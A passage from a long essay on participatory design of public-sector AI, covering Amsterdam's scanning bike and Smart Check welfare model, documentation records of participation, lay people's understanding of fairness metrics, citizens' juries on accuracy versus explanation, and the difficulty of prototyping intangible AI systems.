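The Situate AI Guidebook, which Anna Kawakami and colleagues published in 2024, is for an earlier stage, when a public agency is still considering a proposal for an AI system. Mushkani describes it as a co-designed toolkit for early deliberation. Agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates work through questions about the system's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and model, and the agency's ability to govern it. The purpose is to decide whether to go ahead, and on what conditions, before the agency has spent much money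 or staff time.

The guidebook gives these groups a reason to talk, but the agency still makes the decision. Pandey and Saxena quote one public-sector director who said sharing power "feels a little foreign".

ECNL released the first version of its framework in 2023 and revised it after two pilots, one in Amsterdam and one with the chat platform Discord. Discord's safety team builds models to detect abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL found that joining at the ideas stage let it influence several parts of the product, although it had less concrete information to share with people.

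### Amsterdam's scanning vehicle

In 2023 Amsterdam's Computer Vision Team set out to develop a "scan bike" (City of Amsterdam, 2024), a bicycle that would use cameras and image-recognition software to recognise and locate objects on the street. It could speed up street maintenance and urban planning, but residents could reasonably worry that the cameras would also record them.

ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes how the city involved residents at three levels. It surveyed 862 people online about their main concerns. About 40 interested respondents then discussed trade-offs and alternatives in a focus group. Finally, a panel of 15, including both supporters and critics of AI, worked on the design in a series of intensive sessions. The City of Amsterdam's *Citizen panel* dates the panel to 2024. The city set aside €30,000 for participation, and its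 tender required AI suppliers to facilitate residents' input.

The team changed how it would retain data in response to privacy concerns. It also changed the vehicle's appearance, how people could identify it, and when, where and how often it would scan. After each session, the team shared a summary. It recorded residents' concerns word for word and either linked them to design decisions or explained why it couldn't do what they wanted. When participants asked to use Microsoft Teams less, it switched to email and WhatsApp.

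These changes are real, and how concerns led to decisions is better documented than in most projects. But the changes mainly affect how the city uses the vehicle and its data. ECNL reports no change to the recognition model or its training examples, and doesn't give the old or new retention period, so it is hard to tell how much more privacy residents gained.

Some people in the focus group asked whether the vehicle should exist at all and looked for less intrusive alternatives. ECNL praises the team for making room for this discussion. But participation added months to the project, and some people felt that it was slowing development without improving the result. To save time, the team continued technical development while residents were still talking, so stopping the project would have become more expensive with every session. There is no sign that residents could have prevented the vehicle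 from being built.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for identifying welfare applications that might contain serious errors or fraud. Reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of it through a public records request and interviewed people on both sides for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city planned for it to eventually replace the caseworkers who chose which applications to send to investigators.

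The city had good reason to try, because more than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, and an investigation could delay money that people badly needed. It hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The people whom Smart Check would score already had an official advisory body, the Participation Council. It consisted of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the plan to them in autumn 2021, about two years into the project and well past the point at which the Situate AI Guidebook would have brought them in. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The City of Amsterdam's own account of the project lists three objections:

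- Variables such as year of birth could build discrimination into the model.
- The intrusion into applicants' privacy was disproportionate, because few applications were irregular. (The council's letter put fraud at about 3%.)
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city dropped age and other variables that might discriminate, but kept going. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the full council would never have backed Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may have been right that no revision would have persuaded its members. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal slightly increased trust in welfare AI but did not change their basic rejection of it. But if no revision could satisfy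 the people affected, the city had even more reason to ask them before building anything.

Tests in May 2022 supported the worry about discrimination. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The team reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly investigated, which was how the city defined fairness. It also checked the caseworkers' decisions and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

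The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, shortly before it began. Over the following months, the model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also reviewed. Accounts of the results conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center's investigation, the model flagged more people instead of fewer, was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The City of Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reporters' account seems more reliable, because they had data from the pilot and no stake in the project. On either account, the city could not rule out discrimination.

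For that reason Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had recommended this earlier in the month. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased.

The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role", which is fair as far as the variables are concerned. But the Participation Council's main advice was to stop, and the city did so 20 months later because of the pilot's results. Council member Anke van der Vliet said the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot.

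### What case studies can show

A case study can show that something is possible. Amsterdam's vehicle shows that a city can ask residents about a surveillance technology and then change how it handles the data. A case study can also refute a general claim. Smart Check is a counterexample to the claim that good procedure guarantees a fair model. Its team ran bias tests, consulted experts and, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry on the system in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, completed three assessments.

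It is much harder to show that a guideline caused an improvement. Amsterdam's engineers might have changed the vehicle's data retention anyway, perhaps on a lawyer's advice. ECNL had no similar project without a residents' panel for comparison. And no one can tell from one project whether the three levels of involvement worked better than, say, the survey alone would have.

The cases are also few and were not selected at random. Both of ECNL's pilots were with organisations willing to try its framework, and Discord's chief legal officer actively supported the work. The pilots may therefore show how well the framework works when managers want it to succeed, but not when managers are indifferent. The Aarhus group had a similar problem because it picked its five case studies from projects its members already knew.

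The organisers of participatory projects often write the accounts of them. ECNL co-wrote the framework, supported the Amsterdam pilot and then published the case study. The case study reports that participants found the sessions "fun and stimulating" and trusted the city more, but it gives no figures, and ECNL's own checklist suggests using independent evaluators. The journalists who covered Smart Check had no such stake in it, but journalists also select their cases, and a welfare algorithm makes a better story when it fails.

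Some of these weaknesses would be easy to fix. A team could write down its intended design before the first meeting, so that outsiders could see what changed. It could show the old and new designs to residents who had not taken part, without telling them which was which. It could also decide in advance what would count as failure. ECNL's account of the vehicle does not mention any result that would have counted against the framework.

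### A minimum record

Common guidelines would also make case studies easier to compare, since most of them describe different things. One report might give the number of workshops and another the participants' opinions of them, which makes it hard to tell which project gave people more influence. Mushkani proposes that every record include at least the lifecycle stage, the participants (as groups or organisations, not named individuals), the decisions they influenced, and the mechanism that linked their input to those decisions. He would treat a project's claim to be participatory as insufficiently documented if it left out the stage, the mechanism or the influence. He presents this as a minimum standard for documentation, not a certificate of quality.

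For the two Amsterdam projects, the record might look like this:

| | Scanning vehicle | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Design and conditions of use | Model development, about two years into the project |
| Participants | 862 survey respondents, a focus group of about 40 and a panel of 15 | Participation Council of up to 15 |
| Decisions influenced | Data retention, the vehicle's appearance, and when, where and how often it scans | Which variables the model used |
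| Mechanism | Residents' concerns linked to design decisions, with reasons for refusals | Formal advice that the city could decline |

Surprisingly, the project that ended badly gave lay people more influence over the model itself, because the Participation Council's objections changed what information went into it, while residents in the more successful project mainly changed the rules for using the vehicle. With a few hundred records like these, researchers could start to check whether projects that involve people earlier also give them more influence, or whether written advice achieves less than a panel that meets regularly.

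Staff can fill in a common form without thinking, and a small community group may resent the paperwork. Limiting the form to four items keeps both problems manageable. The bigger weakness is that the table has no place to record that the Participation Council told the city to stop, which was the council's most important message.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena would attribute this omission to the legibility trap, since a demand to stop doesn't fit the categories in official records. The trap also depends on two other conditions. An institution can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories for recording participation before anyone takes part. More detailed records don't help, because the institution has still chosen the categories in advance.

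Pandey and Saxena coded each document for five things: who speaks, how the document describes people's input, how it justifies decisions, where community views appear, and what is missing. They point out, for example, that the sentence where Allegheny County counts its meetings includes nothing that people said at them.

The evidence on missing objections is weaker. Pandey and Saxena meant to include one document by a community group for each case, to compare with the official ones, but all eight Allegheny documents are official or commissioned. The objection about poverty comes from a 2019 academic study outside their collection. Vaithianathan co-wrote that study and was first author of the report on how the county's model was developed, so the objection reached at least one of the people behind the tool.

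All three of their cases are American, and Amsterdam only partly fits the argument. The city's website records that the Participation Council wanted Smart Check to end, and why. The council could put its refusal on the official record because it wrote its own advice and didn't have to fit its views into somebody else's form. The city's response fits the argument better. It acted on the complaint about variables, which its engineers could fix, but went ahead despite the council's clear demand to stop, which it had no obligation to follow. It later described the process as meaningful participation.

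Recording dissent on purpose is therefore a simple answer to part of the problem. Mushkani proposes disagreement logs in his thesis, and *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, includes a log of arguments, judgements and counter-judgements. The minimum record could have a fifth item for objections to having the system at all, together with the organiser's reply. Pandey and Saxena themselves want agencies to publish demands not to deploy a system, which would be pointless if official records could never hold such demands.

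Better records don't give anyone the power to enforce a refusal. Pandey and Saxena are more convincing on this point. They attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions, most of which concern authority more than record-keeping: a rule, in place before any meeting, that allows the answer to be no; an oversight body legally independent of the agency; a burden of proof that falls on the agency; and an annual review.

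Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single case in which a well-designed method, without outside legal authority, gave a community genuine accountability over a public AI system already in use. They found none in the research they reviewed. The scanning vehicle may be such a case, because residents obtained several changes without any legal power over the project. But the city could have refused every request. If "genuine accountability" means being able to force a change, a design method could never provide it alone, and no case could count against the theory.

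A fairer test might be whether an organiser has ever given up something it badly wanted because participants objected. Smart Check fails this test because the city stopped only after its own pilot went badly. ECNL reports no such concession for the vehicle. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, so it cannot test the city's willingness again.

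## Technical complexity: what lay participants need to understand

The members of Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop Smart Check, although most of them probably couldn't have built a model like it. A sceptic may doubt that people in that position can judge a model well, and may think this is a good reason for lay people to take so little part in training one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

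1. To shape a decision well, a person has to understand what it depends on.
2. The main decisions in building a model depend on technical facts.
3. Lay people cannot learn those facts in the time a project has.
4. So lay people cannot shape the main decisions well.

Participatory designers have had similar doubts. In 2018 Tone Bratteteig, who had assessed the Scandinavian projects in the 1990s, and Guri Verne asked whether AI makes participatory design obsolete. *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies* (Hossain and Ahmed, 2021) summarises one of Bratteteig and Verne's worries, which is that designers will struggle to explain a trained model to anyone else because they can't foresee everything it will do.

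The argument is somewhat convincing. Claimants who persuade the city to drop postcodes from the rent-support model may change very little if the model also uses the landlord's name and one landlord owns most of the flats in a poor district. The model could still treat neighbourhoods differently, even though the claimants may think they have stopped it from doing so.

### Secrecy, training and scale

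Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three reasons why a model can be opaque, meaning that people can't see how it reaches its results. A company or public body may keep the details secret, or people may lack the technical training to understand them. The third reason is that the model may combine so much information in so many ways that nobody can follow the process, even with full access and the right training.

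Teaching helps only when the obstacle is a lack of training. If the vendor of the rent-support model refuses to reveal which information it uses, a statistics course won't help the claimants, and the city needs a contract that requires disclosure. If the model has millions of adjustable settings, even the vendor's engineers can't trace a score through all of them. They can test the model, for instance by changing one fact in an application and checking whether the score changes, and they could show claimants the results in a few minutes.

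Some of what lay people don't understand about a large model is also unknown to specialists. That shared gap is a weak reason to leave the decisions to specialists, though it may be a good reason to choose a simpler model. Hossain and Ahmed point out that Bratteteig and Verne had only neural networks in mind, and that other methods are easier to explain. Their example is "nearest neighbours", which gives a new case the same result as the past cases it most resembles.

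### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

Suppose the city tests its model on 1,000 old applications, 100 of them from people who were not eligible for rent support. The city has to decide how high a score should trigger a check by a caseworker, and the vendor offers two settings.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants caught | 80 | 50 |
| Ineligible applicants missed | 20 | 50 |
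| Eligible applicants wrongly flagged | 70 | 10 |
| Total checks | 150 | 60 |
| Share of flagged applicants who are ineligible | 53% | 83% |

A claimant can choose between these settings without knowing what algorithm the vendor used. The lower threshold catches 30 more ineligible applicants but delays 60 more eligible ones, so the claimant has to decide whether catching one ineligible person justifies delaying two eligible people. If each wrong payment costs the city $2,000 and each check costs $100, the lower threshold saves an extra $51,000 (30 × $2,000 minus 90 × $100), or $850 for each additional eligible person whose rent arrives late. Someone who has received an eviction notice probably knows more than the vendor about whether that saving justifies the delay.

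This is a counterexample to the premise that the main decisions depend on technical facts. Delgado and colleagues counted the threshold as part of the model itself, and the choice depends mostly on how bad each kind of mistake is. However, the claimants would need specialists to answer several other questions:

- **Are the labels right?** The city knows which 100 applicants were ineligible only from earlier investigations, which may have been wrong.
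- **How precise are the figures?** With only 100 ineligible applicants in the test, a catch rate of 80% could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.
- **Will next year's applicants be similar?** If only 50 in 1,000 were ineligible and the error rates stayed the same, the lower threshold would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag about 74 eligible people. Most of the flagged applicants would then be eligible.
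- **Who is wrongly flagged?** If 300 of the 900 eligible applicants were born abroad and they made up 35 of the 70 wrongly flagged, they would be twice as likely as other eligible applicants to have their money delayed.
- **Is there a better option?** Another model might catch 80 ineligible applicants and wrongly flag only 30 eligible ones.

Claimants could ask all of these questions themselves, but they would have to trust somebody else's answers. The Participation Council raised something close to the third question when it objected that few applications were irregular. The question about better options is particularly important because whoever draws up the two settings has already made much of the decision.

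The example also shows that "understand" can mean two things. To choose well, people need to know what their choice will do, but they don't necessarily need to know how the model calculates a score, just as a patient can decide whether a drug's side effects are tolerable without studying pharmacology. It is harder to know what a choice will do when people are choosing which information the model uses, because the effect of removing one item, such as the landlord's name, depends on what else the model can use. The argument from complexity is therefore stronger for that kind of choice.

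### Tests of whether people understand fairness

Choosing a fairness measure, a formula for comparing how a system treats different people or groups, falls between these two cases. It is partly a moral choice, but the formulas are easy to misread.

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether ordinary Americans could understand such measures. They presented each one as a rule that a manager must follow, without mentioning algorithms. One rule was demographic parity, under which women's share of the job offers must equal their share of the applicants. Participants read the rule and then answered nine questions about it, such as whether it always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified people. (It doesn't, because the most qualified people might nearly all be of one sex.)

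In the first survey, 147 people answered an average of 6.2 questions correctly. The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules:

- demographic parity,
- qualified men and qualified women must be turned down at the same rate,
- unqualified men and unqualified women must receive offers at the same rate,
- both kinds of mistake must be equally common for men and women.

The average score was 53% after Saha and colleagues dropped questions that didn't measure understanding consistently. Seven of the nine original questions were true/false or yes/no, so someone who guessed every answer might get around four right. The 53% average may therefore not be much better than guessing.

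The rule about qualified people who are turned down was the hardest. Participants scored 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity, after accounting for education. Several wrote that they didn't see why a manager would reject qualified candidates. People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. This is worrying if the people with the least education are also the most likely to be harmed by a biased model.

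In the first survey, people who felt more confident about applying the rule tended to score higher, but in the second there was no such relationship. So an organiser can't assume that claimants have understood just because they say they have.

Saha and colleagues also found that people who disliked a rule tended to understand it better. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of 9, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed, but the link was very weak in the second survey. The link might mean that understanding a rule helps people see its drawbacks. Saha and colleagues also raise the more troubling possibility that people who understand bias in AI least are the least likely to protest it.

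These results support the sceptic, but only for very short explanations. The surveys took about 15 minutes, and participants had a written explanation, with pictures in the second survey. Unlike people in a workshop, they had nobody to ask questions.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) gave people more time and help in *EARN Fairness*. They recruited 18 people with no AI background and showed them a model that rates people's credit as good or bad. Each participant spent an hour with an interactive tool that explained eight fairness measures, partly through individual cases. Participants picked their three favourites and later met in teams for another hour to agree on a choice.

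Nobody put demographic parity first, although Luo and colleagues describe it as the measure AI researchers use most. These were the most popular first choices:

- **Conditional statistical parity (7 people):** compare groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same employment status.
- **Counterfactual fairness (6 people):** a person's result should stay the same if only their age, sex or foreign-worker status were different.
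- **Consistency (5 people):** similar people should get similar results.

(These add up to 18, but two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first, and two others chose different measures.)

Some participants reasoned in quite sophisticated ways and raised points that specialists also make. One pointed out that age can affect a person's credit history and employment, so comparing only people with the same history may hide unfairness to young people. Another noticed that changing a person's age or sex in the data barely altered the model's results, even though a gap between age groups remained. But each point came from a single participant, and conditional statistical parity might have been popular partly because so few people had thought of the first one.

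Eight participants found the tool mentally demanding, and one called comparing the measures "mind-twisting". The consistency measure relies on nearest neighbours, which Hossain and Ahmed consider easy to explain. One participant argued against the measure in the team session because somebody would have to explain what a "neighbour" was. Others worried about how the tool determined which people were similar. This is the difficult part of the idea, and it is easy to leave out of an explanation.

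All three teams agreed on a combination of measures, which may have been a sensible compromise. Two wanted to start with conditional statistical parity and use individual measures as a backup, for example when someone complains, and the third chose the reverse order. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that measures can conflict when engineers try to satisfy them together. The teams would then need to know how much of one measure they must give up to get more of the other.

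The study shows that people without training can give relevant reasons for a preference after an hour or two, which is more than the online surveys would suggest. It didn't test whether people had understood the definitions correctly.

In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had faculty members and students learn by building models. Participants used a web tool to build them from a university's past graduate admissions decisions, and discussed what the models showed about how the university chose applicants. The aim was to improve human decisions, not automate them. Because the tool did the programming, participants could focus on which facts about an applicant should count. But university staff and students have far more formal education than most of the public, and education made a considerable difference in Saha and colleagues' survey.

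### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

Two British citizens' juries had much longer to learn. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match the English population on age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the range of public opinion on automated decisions, and excluded anyone with substantial knowledge of the topic. Each juror received £500 plus £25 in expenses.

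Jurors heard from expert witnesses and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding how to deal with offenders. For each use, they chose between three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. The second matched the expert and could show which factors mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

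| Preferred system | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Most accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors had reasons for treating medicine differently from hiring. One group said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." A rejected job applicant, however, can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there was always one best person for a job, and if there isn't, it's unclear what would make a shortlist accurate. That is a good objection to a shortlisting model, and people can make it without knowing how deep learning works.

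The verdicts differ from what doctors tend to say. In an earlier survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred explainable AI, but van der Veer and colleagues note that the physicians didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a larger group of laypeople about a similar trade-off. Participants had to pass comprehension checks before using a slider to choose between accuracy and explanation, and they too put accuracy first.

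Both studies told people that more accurate systems tend to be harder to explain. But as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, and then nobody has to choose between accuracy and explanation. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to give jurors clear options, not to match real systems. If the trade-off was mostly imaginary, jurors could weigh it well and still reach the wrong policy. The sceptic is right that this part of the decision depends on a technical fact.

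The evidence jurors heard may have influenced them in other ways. The witnesses on medicine included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those on recruitment and criminal justice were all potential users of the systems rather than people the systems would assess. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2019), which helped commission the juries, acknowledged that jurors may have trusted the systems too much because the sessions emphasised their accuracy and did not cover their limitations enough. Although both juries saw the same materials, they also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one.

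Even so, the juries are probably the best evidence here that lay people can learn enough in the time available. Their members arrived with little knowledge, had good reasons for distinguishing between uses of AI, and influenced guidance that the regulator wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. But five days is a lot to ask of people, and most projects offer only a few hours.

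### Does learning change people's views?

An organiser might conclude that people learned nothing from a workshop if their opinions stay the same. Studies of deliberative polls suggest that learning and changing one's mind often go together. In these polls, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Researchers have found that participants often know more afterwards and that their average opinions can shift considerably.

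*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study three possible uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme, and deciding on parole. Participants became more supportive of AI overall after learning about these uses. The study had a control group, so outside events are unlikely to explain the difference. *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) also cites earlier research that found deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about AI.

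This seems to conflict with Saha and colleagues' finding that people who understood a fairness rule better liked it less. Both can be true, because someone can become more supportive of using AI in welfare and more critical of a particular formula. Saha and colleagues found only a correlation, while Arnesen and colleagues ran an experiment. But the experiment tested a whole event, including briefing materials, experts and conversations, so it doesn't prove that knowledge alone made people more supportive. A reassuring expert could have the same effect. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, co-wrote the Arnesen paper, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful.

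Deliberative polls are also limited because their organisers write the options in advance, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out. Organisers might ask how strongly people support using AI in parole decisions, but not whether they would prefer to hire more parole officers. Participants could then learn a lot about the options they are given without finding out that there are others.

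Some newer studies found that opinions changed less. In December 2024 vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, held a workshop on regulating AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 30% of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, which the paper treats as a sign of entrenched views. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied people whose preferred policy had lost, testing an AI interviewer and a visualisation of other people's views. Those who saw the visualisation said they had learned about the topic and changed their views slightly, but surveys before and after showed no change in their support for the policy.

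Neither result means that people failed to learn. A person may come to understand the other side much better and still disagree with it, and after three meetings with city staff, the Participation Council still wanted the city to stop. The bigger problem is that the 2026 experiment relied on participants' own reports of what they had learned, and Saha and colleagues' second survey suggests such reports may be unreliable. A short quiz on the actual system, before and after the sessions, would measure learning better than self-reports or a count of how many people changed their minds.

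### The dispute over teaching

Organisers disagree about how much to teach people before asking for their ideas. For *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women*, Zytko and Aljasim (2022) worked with women, mostly in their late teens and early twenties, on AI that could warn users of dating apps and similar services about risky meetings. Most participants knew little or nothing about AI, so the researchers gave presentations and ran exercises to introduce it. This took "vital time away from participants expressing their own designs", and the researchers worried that their examples would influence those designs.

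The group did not get as far as building a model in its four sessions. Zytko and Aljasim needed a separate study for that, with mostly new participants, so most of the people who had the first introduction didn't get to use it on a model. The women in the new study proposed factors for a model to consider, such as the crime rate at the meeting place, how many people would be there, and reviews by other women. Their models differed widely because they had different ideas of what was risky. They didn't need much technical knowledge to decide what counts as a risk, but a specialist would still have to find out whether any of these factors predict harm.

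Stimson and Raper advise developers to avoid "educating" end users, whom they regard as the experts on their own needs. They recommend mutual learning instead, as in the Scandinavian projects. Starting with a lecture can give participants the impression that their own knowledge doesn't count until they have learned what the developers know. But Stimson and Raper also say that adults appreciate help from people who know more than they do. They probably object to one-sided or patronising teaching more than to explaining how a system works.

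Without an explanation, participants may discuss things the system doesn't do. Zytko, Furlo and Aljasim (2022), in *Human-AI Interaction for User Safety in Social Matching Apps*, warn that popular culture gives people a distorted picture of AI, and that participants need to understand what they are designing. A claimant might wrongly believe that the rent-support model reads her social media posts and can reject her application by itself. She could spend an evening arguing against both and never learn that the vendor retrains the model on her data, which she might strongly object to.

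Existing products can shape lay participants' ideas even when researchers don't guide them. Zytko and colleagues noticed that participants' early designs were mostly variations on existing dating apps. They got more original ideas by asking participants to imagine an app from ten years in the future, though this also steered them. They have since found that storyboards of a user's experience work well as introductions, because people can respond to a situation without first learning general facts about AI.

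The order of activities can help too. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 American educators about AI for exploring careers. They first asked about the educators' current practice and ideas, then showed a five-minute video of possible features, and then had the educators design a system on an online whiteboard. Because the researchers recorded when each idea appeared, they could tell which concerns the educators already had and which were reactions to the video. However, the educators had only about five minutes to speak before the video, and they were experts in their field. People who know less about the subject may need longer to work out what they think.

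This approach lets others see the influence of an introduction but doesn't remove it. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) gave their participants a short introduction to AI, and similarly admit in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* that computer scientists can't be neutral about what to include. The organisers of the British juries went further by publishing their materials and having three independent people check them for bias. The regulator still thought the sessions may have made the systems sound too reliable, so outside checks are useful but can't guarantee balance.

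For the rent-support model, it would make sense to ask claimants about late payments and past mistakes first, and then spend half an hour explaining how the model works. They would need to know what information it uses, what happens to a flagged application, how often it is wrong and who can overrule it. They could probably skip neural networks. Someone who opposes the model should help write the explanation, because the vendor's staff may not think its worst features are worth mentioning.

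Claimants also don't have to learn everything themselves. Kristen Nygaard worked alongside the Norwegian metalworkers, and the city could similarly pay for a statistician whom the claimants' association chooses and can dismiss. That statistician could also steer the claimants, but would at least have a reason to tell them that a landlord's name can stand in for a postcode.

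## Intangibility: designing something that cannot be seen or held

An AI system is intangible in that people can't see, hold or watch the thing they are supposed to help design. A statistician can't put the rent-support model on a table for claimants to look at. The graphic workers in the UTOPIA project, by contrast, could act out their jobs with paper boxes, because a mouse and a laser printer are objects and a box of the right size in the right place is a fair substitute for them.

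Intangibility is a different problem from complexity. Suppose the city replaced its model with a simple rule: one point for each missing document, one for each recent change of address, and a check for anyone with three points. The rule would be easy to apply, but a claimant whose rent arrived late would have no way of noticing it. A car is far more complicated, yet someone who can't explain its gearbox can still drive it and complain about the seats.

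The model has no physical form, so claimants encounter only its effects, such as a letter or a late payment. Its behaviour also appears only after training, so nobody can draw how it will score applications the way an architect draws where the walls will go. *Human-Centered AI Product Prototyping with No-Code AutoML* (2024) concludes from earlier research that people need a functioning model to preview what an AI product will do. Early participants therefore have nothing to try, and by the time a working model exists, the vendor has already chosen the data.

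*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) points out that AI systems evolve as they accumulate data, so early design decisions don't fix how a system will eventually behave.

Finally, some harms are visible only across many cases. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged about 12% of eligible applicants born abroad and 6% of the others. A claimant who knew ten eligible people from each group would expect about one wrong flag among the first ten and fewer than one among the second, so she could hardly detect a pattern.

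### Bratteteig and Verne's argument

*Does AI make PD obsolete?* (Bratteteig and Verne, 2018) traces all the new difficulties that AI creates for participatory design (PD) to the fact that AI technologies change unpredictably over time.

Participatory designers usually build a prototype, let people try it, and ask whether a design decision was right. People's judgement of an AI prototype may not apply to the finished product if more training will change how it behaves. As Hossain and Ahmed summarise the argument, people can evaluate an AI design only over time, which a project's schedule doesn't allow, so evaluation as a step in design loses its meaning. Using an AI system can also train it, and people who know this may be so careful not to teach it the wrong things that it becomes less useful to them.

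Bratteteig and Verne still found classic methods useful for parts of the design process. According to Hossain and Ahmed, Bratteteig and Verne also suggested discussing possible futures and acting out more elaborate scenarios to avoid unwanted outcomes. But Hossain and Ahmed also say Bratteteig and Verne argued that AI "does make PD obsolete", which is harsher than Bratteteig and Verne's own conclusion.

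Hossain and Ahmed respond to the problem of time by proposing an alliance between participants and managers, in which only the allied managers could approve a model for use. This might protect participants' wishes after the workshops end, but it doesn't help anyone foresee what the model will do. They respond to the worry about training through use by arguing that AI already has limited value for marginalised people, because most of its data comes from others. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry.

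A better reply is that many models don't change while people use them. The rent-support model changes only when the vendor retrains it, once a year. Before each switch, the city could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 applications, show claimants the differences, and let their association delay the new version.

The argument is stronger for chatbots, which can answer the same question differently each time and whose vendors can replace the underlying model. Elmqvist and colleagues want communities to keep reviewing such behaviour. This is sensible but demanding, since most projects in Delgado and colleagues' review never held a second meeting with the same people.

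### Trying a working model

Designers used to struggle to show people even a rough version of an AI product, because building one took considerable expertise. They often ran "Wizard of Oz" tests instead, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. *PromptInfuser* (2023) reports that large language models have greatly reduced the expertise needed. City staff could now write instructions for a chatbot that explains the rent-support rules, and claimants could try it on the first evening.

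For this kind of system, Bratteteig and Verne's argument is much weaker than it was in 2018, because people can object to an answer they have just read without knowing any technical terms. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* suggests building participation around practical tasks of this sort. Organisers would ask people about problems, fears and experiences with similar technologies rather than about values or principles, and participants would vote on which responses resonate with them.

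But a short trial can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice about eviction in one conversation out of 500. If 20 claimants each have ten conversations with it, the chance that none of them will see the mistake is about two in three (0.998^200 ≈ 0.67).

People may also use a system differently after its release. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of an AI coding agent that people use for routine debugging during a two-week experiment and for code migrations afterward. No amount of data from the experiment can show how well the agent handles migrations, because nobody gave it any. Some users also get better at writing instructions, while others never come back after a bad first experience, even if the model improves.

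*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) adds that people are still often unaware of what generative AI can do, or expect too much of it. Familiarity with existing systems also limits the alternatives people can imagine, as *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) notes and the early dating-app designs suggested.

Claimants would learn even less from trying out the rent-support model. A claimant could enter her own details and see her score, but this wouldn't reveal that the model flags people born abroad twice as often. The city would need many cases to detect that. *From More to Better* describes "shadow" evaluations, in which a company runs a new model on the same live cases as the current one but shows users only the current model's results. The city could run its model alongside the caseworkers and publish the differences between the model's results and theirs before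 anyone's rent depended on it. Amsterdam did something similar in its Smart Check pilot and decided to stop because of the results.

### Objects that people can discuss

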